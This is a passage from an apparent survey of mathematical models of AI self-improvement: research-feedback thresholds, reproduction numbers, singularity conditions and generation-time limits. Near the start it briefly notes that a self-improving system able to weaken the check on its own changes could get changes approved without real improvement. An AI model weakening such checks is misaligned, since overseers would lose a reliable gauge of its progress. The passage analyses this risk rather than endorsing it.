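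Any system with a fixed amount of memory meets the condition, but this may not help much. A model with 27 billion 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 432 billion, and that bound is too large to guarantee anything useful about changes that developers choose using a few thousand test questions.

Wang and colleagues' safeguard, which combines a cap on flexibility with a required gain on separate validation data, also limits how long improvement can last. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best model the cap allows has an error rate of 10 per cent, and every accepted change must cut the true error by at least 1 point. The system can make at most 20 changes. To improve further, it must raise the cap, and doubling the cap requires roughly twice as much validation data to keep the check equally precise.

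Users and experiments can supply that data, but the theorem assumes independent examples from a single unchanging source. Their data often doesn't fit that assumption, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next and the world changes. The system must also be unable to weaken the check, because otherwise it could get more changes approved without improving. Wang and colleagues suggest either enforcing the check from outside or requiring every change to the check to keep the same cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect whatever protects the check.

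## When feedback outweighs rising difficulty

A system with a reliable check on its work and plenty of room to learn can still slow down, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Economists have long studied this problem in ordinary research. In their models where AI does some of the research, growth accelerates past a threshold at which the extra research that better AI makes possible more than offsets the rising difficulty.

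### Jones's research equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half as much training compute to reach the same performance. L is the amount of research labour, and

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The constant δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ describes the returns to parallel work and is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many people. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to L^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff and β = 0.5, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples.

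Research labour therefore has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI could supply the extra labour without any new hardware. Suppose that AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, C. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to efficiency, so L = C × A. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

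yearly improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with efficiency only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. With the values swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent. The step from A to L assumes that whatever reduces the compute needed to train AI also reduces the compute needed to run it by the same factor.

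Papers on this condition define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Other writers use it for the ratio λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. Both equal 1 at the threshold but generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 2.

AI doesn't have to do all the research for growth to accelerate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add human and AI labour together. If AI supplies half of the total, 1 per cent more efficiency brings only half a per cent more labour, which halves the feedback. The condition becomes

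AI's share of research labour × λ > β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, a system with a fixed human staff slows down until AI supplies half of the labour, then starts to speed up. With β = 0.5, AI would have to supply about 83 per cent. If β is greater than λ, even full automation doesn't make the system speed up.

### Adding up the paths

Jones's equation assumes that λ and β are constant. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and ask only how strongly each quantity currently responds to the others. They draw the research process as a diagram of arrows, each labeled with an elasticity, and look for every path that leads from efficiency back to its own improvement.

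The basic model has two feedback paths. The direct path is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. Suppose its elasticity is 0.5. The other path runs through AI capability. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.75 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.4 per cent, this path's elasticity is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a path because each effect acts on the result of the one before. The elasticities of separate paths add, so the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

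The total elasticity is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, raising the 0.4 to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β and the path through capability has an elasticity of λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, so the threshold is again λ = β.

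Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a ratio. They divide the strength of the capability path, which is the feedback, by the amount that the direct path falls short of 1, which is the rising difficulty. In the example, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 at first and 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 after AI becomes more useful.

The result holds only while the elasticities stay the same. A system may be above the threshold for a year and then fall back below it because some input that AI can't provide has become scarce.

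### How scarce inputs weaken a path

AI research needs people, computing power and data as well as ideas. If AI is good at writing code but poor at judging which questions are worth asking, people will still have to do the judging, and each further gain in coding ability will speed up research less. If data is scarce, better algorithms will also improve models less. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data, in which case data may not run short.

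Most of the dispute is about experiments. Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, so more thought about which experiments to run can make up for running fewer. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. The table shows how much research effort increases when research labour grows but computing power stays fixed, assuming both inputs start at the same level and carry equal weight.

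| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, growth still accelerates in the long run when λ > β. At exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share, so with equal weights half of λ must exceed β. Below 1, research effort is capped however many AI researchers there are, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because then human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

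Companies that train ever larger models may also need ever larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in a second version of their model, which counts how many experiments near the size of the newest AI model a company can run. Better algorithms don't raise that number, since they make the experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments of a given quality. Which view is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If AI were better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, researchers could learn more with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu fitted both versions to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers about whether labour and computing power are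 substitutes.

A shortage of computing power for training can block the loop even if research goes well. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing, because the new algorithms work only in bigger training runs. Algorithmic progress seems to have been faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different methods.

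Even with enough chips, research may not divide neatly among millions of AI researchers. Jones's equation accounts for this by raising the number of researchers, L, to a power λ below 1, but it still allows any pace of progress if L is large enough. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change, and some tests can start only after others finish.

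Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. If this coordination technology, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual condition still applies. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

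This weakens the common argument that an explosion is likely because AI algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. In the standard model, that record implies that λ is greater than β. In Trammell's model, it doesn't settle whether an explosion would occur, although one on fixed inputs would still be ruled out if algorithms had improved more slowly than inputs grew. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, so the hundredth copy may add little. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

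### Acceleration in one part only

AI is likely to help with some parts of model building much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient lowers the total from 100 to 55, and even infinite efficiency would lower it only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress accelerates while the improvable step still uses a large share of the compute, then stalls. A low limit on how efficient a step can become has the same effect. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

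They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as with code that runs a finished model. A new model architecture is harder to check because its value may show only after an expensive training run.

AI may also get better at improving algorithms without much effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability enters the condition for algorithms to accelerate. For broad capability to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving it.

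For example, suppose that the total elasticity is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 15 per cent, and that each doubling also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capability by 19 per cent, perhaps because the data for other skills is running out. Broad capability then grows about 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93). The AI would improve at AI research at an accelerating rate while its progress at other work slowed. Its research could still improve other skills, for instance if the narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

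### When growth pays for more research

The models so far hold computing power fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that covers any number of such feedback loops at once.

In the earlier example, efficiency has a total elasticity of 0.8, so research on its own is below the threshold. Suppose that 1 per cent more capability brings in 0.4 per cent more revenue, and that purchases of computing power rise in proportion to revenue. More computing power makes models more capable and allows more experiments. The table gives the resulting elasticities, using an illustrative value for the effect of experiments.

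| | 1 per cent more efficiency | 1 per cent more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in efficiency | +0.8 per cent | +0.6 per cent |
| Yearly additions of computing power | +0.3 per cent | +0.3 per cent |

Neither efficiency nor computing power could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can. If efficiency is growing by 10 per cent a year and computing power by 4 per cent, the yearly improvement in efficiency grows by 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 10.4 per cent, faster than efficiency itself. The yearly addition to computing power grows by 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 per cent, faster than the existing stock. Both growth rates therefore rise.

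In general, feedback outweighs rising difficulty when the dominant eigenvalue of the table is above 1. This number is the combined elasticity once the quantities are growing in a stable proportion to one another, and here it is about 1.04. If better AI brought in no revenue, the second row would be zero and the eigenvalue would be 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the same test into a sum that shows where the feedback comes from. In the example, better algorithms contribute 0.6, computing power for training 0.3, and computing power for research 0.18, for a total of 1.08. This total differs from the eigenvalue, but both are on the same side of 1 as long as neither the direct path nor the loop through training compute is above the threshold alone.

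In one of these loops, capable models earn money, the money buys more training compute, and the compute makes the next model more capable, even without better algorithms. The revenue can be that of a single company or, in a broader economic model, the output of the whole economy. The economic loops are slower because data centres take time to build, so they could act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile.

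Davidson and colleagues simulated a version of the model calibrated to recent AI trends. With all software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors automated, simulated capability became infinite within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This answers part of Whitfill and Wu's objection, which assumes a fixed supply of computing power, but it doesn't help if the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI.

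### The reproduction number

An improvement in AI takes time to speed up research, because people have to test the new model, release it and build it into their work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. In the model, x is the logarithm of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, so a rise of 0.01 means that the tasks cost about 1 per cent less. Its yearly rise is

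r × f(x now) × exp(Φ(x a time τ ago)).

Here r has a third meaning, the basic productivity of research. The function f falls as research gets harder, Φ is the help researchers get from AI, and τ is the delay.

Three quantities determine how strong the feedback is:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in x would speed up research if people could use everything the AI produced.
- The operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and integration. It can be high with many people involved if they work efficiently, and low for a fully autonomous system whose code keeps failing its tests.
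- The hardening rate, σ, is how much more difficult research becomes with the same small rise in x.

The reproduction number is R = χa / σ. Suppose a = 4, χ = 0.75 and σ = 2, so that R = 1.5. If x rises by an extra 0.01, research slows by 2 per cent because the remaining problems are harder, and after the delay it speeds up by 3 per cent because the AI is better. If human reviewers fell behind and χ dropped to 0.4, the speed-up would be only 1.6 per cent and R would be 0.8.

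Burtsev tests the stability of the process by giving it a small lead over its expected path and asking whether the lead grows. If v is the yearly rise in x, the lead changes each year by

v × (χa × the lead a time τ ago − σ × the lead now).

At the boundary the lead stays constant, so its past and present values are equal. The two terms then cancel exactly when χa = σ, for any v and τ. Every small lead dies away when R < 1, and some grow exponentially when R > 1. This result covers only small changes around one point on the path, so it doesn't imply that capability will grow forever.

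Once R is above 1, speed and delay determine how quickly a lead grows. With R = 1.5, σ = 2 and a delay of half a year, a lead grows by about 9 per cent a year if x rises by 0.1 a year, which would be hard to notice. With research ten times as fast, it grows by 53 per cent a year, and with research a hundred times as fast, by 109 per cent. The growth rate cannot exceed 125 per cent a year, because a lead can at most multiply by R in each half-year cycle.

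### The same boundary in three notations

Without the delay, Burtsev's threshold is the same as the elasticity condition. Let x be the natural logarithm of efficiency, A. The yearly rise in x is then the growth rate of A. A 1 per cent rise in A changes this growth rate by χa − σ per cent, so the growth rate rises with efficiency exactly when R is above 1. The yearly improvement in A is the growth rate multiplied by A itself, which adds 1 to the elasticity:

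total elasticity = 1 + χa − σ.

This is above 1 exactly when χa is greater than σ.

| Model | Feedback | Rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation with AI labour | λ | β |
| Elasticities | Strength of the path through capability | 1 minus the direct path |
| Reproduction number | χa | σ |

In each row, growth accelerates when the feedback divided by the difficulty is above 1. For Jones's equation with AI labour, this ratio, the reproduction number, is λ/β.

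Suppose two identical laboratories follow the same path, but one started a week earlier. Its lead is always what it gained in the past week, so the lead grows only when the growth rate is rising.

### Feedback that fades

Research within one approach to AI may have a limit. Burtsev models this with a scale that runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the present approach. Without feedback, the speed of research is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so it falls to a quarter of its starting value at 0.5 and to a twenty-fifth at 0.8. The hardening rate grows without bound near the limit, so R must eventually fall below 1 if the gain from AI stays finite.

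Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The four scenarios differ only in the recursive gain, a. In all four, χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI improves, and the delay is half a year.

| Scenario | a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
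| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These years are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of growth and no measurements support them. The last two scenarios assume that AI research is already above the threshold. The 24 years to AGI without feedback come from surveys of experts, who may already have allowed for AI's help with research. If they did, the scenarios count some of that help twice. The 72 years between AGI and ASI without feedback follow from the assumption about how steeply difficulty rises near the limit.

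The comparison between scenarios is more informative than the dates. In the smooth scenario, R never gets near 1, yet feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale, well before AGI, but the gains from that period remain. In the rapid scenario, R is still about 1.5 at ASI, so the system passes both AGI and ASI during a single burst.

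A new approach to AI could start another burst of progress by raising the limit. In the weak scenario, R has fallen to about 0.75 by the time the system reaches AGI. If a discovery then raised the limit from 1 to 2, research would become easier again and R would jump to about 2.2. Progress might therefore come in several bursts, each ending when the current approach is nearly exhausted.

### Laboratories that cross together

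Laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even if each would stay below it alone, like the ten companies in the earlier example. Burtsev calculates this with a matrix like Ando's, but includes feedback within each laboratory as well as between laboratories, and divides each effect by the hardening rate at the laboratory that receives it. The group is above the threshold when the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. If each of three laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains 0.25 from each of the other two, their joint reproduction number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1.

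Three more of Burtsev's illustrations compare ways of organising research. In the closed case, laboratories share little, and the leading one starts exactly at the threshold. In the open case, every laboratory is below the threshold, but they share a lot. In the third case, competing blocs of countries put in 50 per cent more research effort than the open group but share less and learn from one another more slowly.

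The competing blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open group and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. But the open group reaches ASI first, after 12.6 years, compared with 13.4 for the blocs and 16.5 for the closed laboratories. Its stronger feedback makes up for its lower effort. The three cases also have different delays, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

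### More speed without more feedback

Extra computing power speeds up research in all these models, but it may not move the system closer to the threshold. In Jones's equation with AI labour and λ = 0.5, sixteen times as much computing power makes growth four times as fast at every level of efficiency, but the growth rate still falls over time if β is greater than 0.5. In Burtsev's model, a higher r speeds up research but leaves R unchanged.

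More computing power moves a system towards the threshold if it strengthens a link in the loop. Where experiments are the bottleneck, more chips let researchers test more of the ideas that AI produces, which raises χ.

A shortage of chips can also delay capable AI without changing R, because software may improve faster than anyone can build the data centres to run it. To illustrate this, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the weak scenario, the software is ready for ASI 11.8 years after AGI. If the world has twice the computing power AGI needs at the time AGI arrives, the hardware for ASI isn't ready until 15.6 years after AGI. If it has eight times what AGI needs, the hardware is ready before the software.

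New chips count as feedback if the company could afford them because its models improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors fund much of AI companies' spending. Their money is part of the loop, just as revenue would be, if they invested because the last model was better than the one before it. If they would have invested anyway, the new chips only add speed.

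## How fast growth becomes above the threshold

When a system's total elasticity is above 1, its growth rate rises with its capability. The growth rate might approach a limit, rise without limit, or rise so steeply that capability becomes infinite on a particular date in the mathematical model. The outcome depends on how quickly improvement speeds up at very high capability and on how long each round of improvement takes.

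### From linear growth to a singularity

Suppose first that capability, A, improves continuously at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. If f is constant, capability grows by the same amount every year. If f is proportional to A, growth is exponential. Growth is faster than every exponential only if the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every finite level.

An elasticity above 1 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a system starts at 100 points and improves by 0.2A − 10 points a year. Its growth rate is 10 per cent at 100 points, 15 per cent at 200 and 19 per cent at 1,000. The elasticity falls from 2 towards 1 but stays above it, so the growth rate keeps rising. Yet the growth rate never reaches 20 per cent, and in the long run growth is only exponential.

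A singularity requires more than faster-than-exponential growth. At a rate of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If f is always positive and this integral is finite, capability passes every finite level before that date. If the integral is infinite, capability is finite on every date.

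If f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter of a time unit, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and from 8 to 16 a sixteenth. All the doublings together take half a unit, so there is a singularity. If f(A) = A log A, using natural logarithms and the same starting point, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units. The doublings keep getting shorter, but only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so their total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

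The table compares several rates for a system that starts at 2.

| Rate f(A) | Growth | Time to reach 1 million | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 999,998 | Infinite |
| log A | Slightly faster than linear | 78,600 | Infinite |
| √A | Quadratic | 1,997 | Infinite |
| A | Exponential | 13.1 | Infinite |
| A log A | Double exponential | 3.0 | Infinite |
| A^1.01 | Singular | 12.2 | 99.3 |
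| A (log A)² | Singular | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| A² | Singular | 0.499999 | 0.5 |

The system with growth rate A log A reaches a million in about a quarter of the time it takes the system with growth rate A^1.01, although only the second has a singularity.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) worked out which growth rates lead to a singularity. If A grows at a rate equal to A raised to a fixed power, any power above 1 produces one. When A starts at 1, the singularity comes after 10 time units with a power of 1.1 and after 1,000 with a power of 1.001. If the rate is instead A times the logarithm of A, growth is double exponential and there is no singularity, but squaring the logarithm produces one.

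Models that use only powers of A therefore treat all faster-than-exponential growth as singular. Ord gives a plausible case where this would be wrong. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. A researcher in a group of a million would then be twice as productive as one in a group of a thousand, and the total rate would be proportional to A log A. But if the researchers also got in one another's way, growth could easily drop below this narrow range.

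The second row of the table comes from a sceptical argument by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Exponential improvements in the inputs to computer chess have brought only linear improvements in playing strength. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, the rate of improvement might be proportional to log A, so squaring A, the system's intelligence, would only double the rate.

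### A latest date for the singularity

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the integral to calculate how late a singularity could be. If the rate of improvement is always at least a × A^p, with a positive and p above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

A₀^(1 − p) / (a × (p − 1)).

This is the time at which capability becomes infinite if it grows at a rate of exactly a × A^p. A system that grows faster gets there sooner. With a starting level of 1, a = 0.1 and p = 1.5, the latest date is 1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20 time units. On the slowest path that satisfies the condition, capability is 4 at time 10 and still only 16 at time 15, but it reaches 100 at time 18 and 10,000 at time 19.8.

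The condition has to hold at every level the system passes through. Jafari and colleagues also give an incorrect formula for a system that starts below the level where the condition begins to hold. For example, if the condition holds only above 4 and the system starts at 1, the formula puts the singularity 10 time units in the past. The theorem also needs the assumption that the system gets from 1 to 4, because it could stall on the way.

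They propose power caps as one way to prevent a singularity. In their model, the rate of improvement is at most a function of capability multiplied by the rate at which the available power lets computers process information. A power cap limits only the second factor. Halving a in the example would delay the singularity on the slowest path from time 20 to time 40. Their theorem rules out a singularity under a fixed cap only if the returns to capability are weak enough that the function of capability has an infinite time integral, as it does when it is proportional to A.

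### Lipschitz rate functions

A Lipschitz condition can also apply to f instead of the capability metric. If f has the same Lipschitz constant L at every level, the rate can rise by at most L for each point of capability gained. This allows exponential growth, but nothing faster:

A(t) ≤ A₀ + (f(A₀) / L) × (e^(Lt) − 1).

A system that starts at 100 points, improves by 10 points a year at first and has L = 0.2 can reach at most 419 points after ten years. The earlier example, with a rate of 0.2A − 10, grows exactly as fast as this limit allows.

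The function A² has no such constant. It is Lipschitz with constant 20 between 0 and 10, but between 0 and 1,000 the constant has to be 2,000, and it keeps rising with the range. Mathematicians call a function locally Lipschitz if it has a constant for every bounded range, even if no single constant works for all levels. Jafari and colleagues assume only this weaker property. It ensures that the growth equation has exactly one solution from each starting point until any singularity, but it doesn't rule out a singularity.

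The global Lipschitz condition is stricter than necessary to rule out a singularity. The function A log A is only locally Lipschitz, because its slope rises without limit, yet it never produces a singularity. Measurements also cannot establish the global condition, because it covers levels of capability that no system has reached.

### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Ord shows that a singularity is much harder to reach when improvement comes in separate rounds.

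At the rate A² in continuous time, a score that starts at 2 becomes infinite after half a year. If each round instead takes a full year and adds A² points, the scores are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the score is finite on every date. The same is true for any f as long as the rounds have a fixed length.

If the length of the rounds can change, there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

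- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite total. If the generation times have an infinite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave capability finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total.

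The two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the generation times add up to four years and the gains have no finite total. For any level you choose, some round takes capability permanently past it, and that round, like every other, finishes before the four years are over.

A very strong result on one condition can't make up for a failure on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of A, where A is current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. It never becomes infinite, because the total time for the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n points. This system reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but gains only about 516 points in its first century.

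A falling doubling time does not prove that a singularity is coming. In the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the average doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first year to 4.3 in the second and 2.2 in the third. It will approach zero, but each round still takes a year, so the quantity is finite at every date.

### Solomonoff's halving times

Faster computers are one way to shorten the rounds. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is

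2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The gains in speed are getting larger, so both conditions hold and the model has a singularity after four years.

The total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. If the researchers in the nth round worked n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds would take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If they worked only n times as fast, the total would be infinite.

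The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is continuous and includes the cost of the machines. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. The time to infinity then depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, infinity comes after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21. (Solomonoff's own figures are about a tenth of a year longer.)

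Spending matters so little because, in the model, twice as many researchers always make twice as much proportional progress, and problems never get harder. In Jones's equation, this means λ is 1 and β is 0, the most favourable values without assuming that ideas get easier to find. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years of the middle case.

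### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some part of the loop, such as a training run or building a chip factory, will probably always take a minimum amount of time, and any such minimum rules out a singularity.

Suppose that no round in the halving example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum removes the singularity, but speed still multiplies by 4,096 every year.

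Once generation time reaches its floor, growth depends on the size of the gains in each round. Growth is linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is still faster than exponential.

Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible and describes how an explosion might then unfold:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
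2. AI does more and more of the work. Generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows down until it stops.

For example, suppose every round adds 50 per cent and generation time falls from a year to a month. Growth rises from 50 per cent a year to about 130-fold a year. Even if the ceiling is a million times higher than the level at which the third phase begins, exponential growth at that pace would reach it in less than three years.

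The ceiling could also be much lower than the limits of intelligence. Capability might stop rising because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the training data lacks information about some subjects. Growth toward a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which gives little early warning of the slowdown. In the standard version, a system at a tenth of its maximum still grows at 90 per cent of its original percentage rate.

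Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit. If the delay before an improvement helps with further research is fixed at τ, and the reproduction number R is above 1, the growth rate of a small lead approaches

(ln R) / τ

as research gets faster. This is the source of the earlier limit of 125 per cent a year for R = 1.5 and a half-year delay. With a one-month delay, a lead could grow about 130-fold in a year. Faster research can't raise the limit unless it also shortens the delay or increases R.

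Burtsev's result concerns a small lead over the expected path while R stays constant, so it caps the lead's growth rate. Ord's result concerns total capability, and a fixed generation time doesn't cap its growth rate, as the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806 shows. Both results are reasons to measure the loop's duration separately from the speed of progress.

### Why data can't show that a singularity lies ahead

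The integral that determines the time to infinity runs over all levels of capability, but measurements cover only the levels that systems have already reached. Suppose one system's capability, A, always grows at a rate of A, while another's grows at that rate only up to 1,000 and at A²/1,000 after that. If both start at 1, they grow identically for the first 6.9 time units, so even perfect data from that period would be the same for both. The second system's capability becomes infinite one time unit later, while the first's never does.

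Two systems can also look alike early on when their equations differ from the start. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a model in which people add to the world's knowledge, W, at a steady rate of 1, and computers add to it at a rate equal to their total power. If total power equals W, growth is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to W, total power is W², and there is a singularity after 1.57 time units. When both systems start from zero knowledge, the second is behind at time 1, with 1.56 units against 1.72. By time 1.5 it is well ahead, with 14.1 against 3.5, but by then 95 per cent of the time before the singularity has passed.

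A singular curve fitted the growth of the world's population well for a time, then failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two students published a growth equation in *Science* that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), the equation extended a long trend in which the population took less and less time to double. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the researchers used 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. In the 1970s and 1980s, the equation's forecasts were more accurate than many demographers' projections. But from about 1993 the population fell behind the curve, partly because birth rates had declined.

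A newborn takes more than a decade to become a parent, so human generation time has a lower bound, and by Ord's theorem the population could never have become infinite in finite time. Even decades of accurate forecasts therefore didn't show that the singularity was real. Knowing the mechanism would have been more useful than having more data.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about statistical tests. They propose estimating the elasticity of improvement from data on computing power, energy and benchmark scores, and testing the hypothesis that it is at most 1. If the test doesn't reject this hypothesis, and the rate of improvement stays below a limit with an infinite time integral, they consider the system certified safe from a singularity. But a test can fail to reject a hypothesis because the data is noisy. An estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3 would pass the test at the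 usual 5 per cent level, even though it is above the threshold. The limit on the rate would be enough by itself to rule out a singularity, but only if it also held at capability levels nobody has observed.

Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how the elasticity changes, and how fast and how far generation times could fall. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

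Growth without a singularity could still be too fast for people to manage. Solomonoff forecast a finite increase, a scientific community 100 times as large, and compared its effect to people first encountering relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. These had actually arrived over about a century, and he thought people had sometimes used new technology very badly even when it came slowly.

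## How the capability scale moves the threshold

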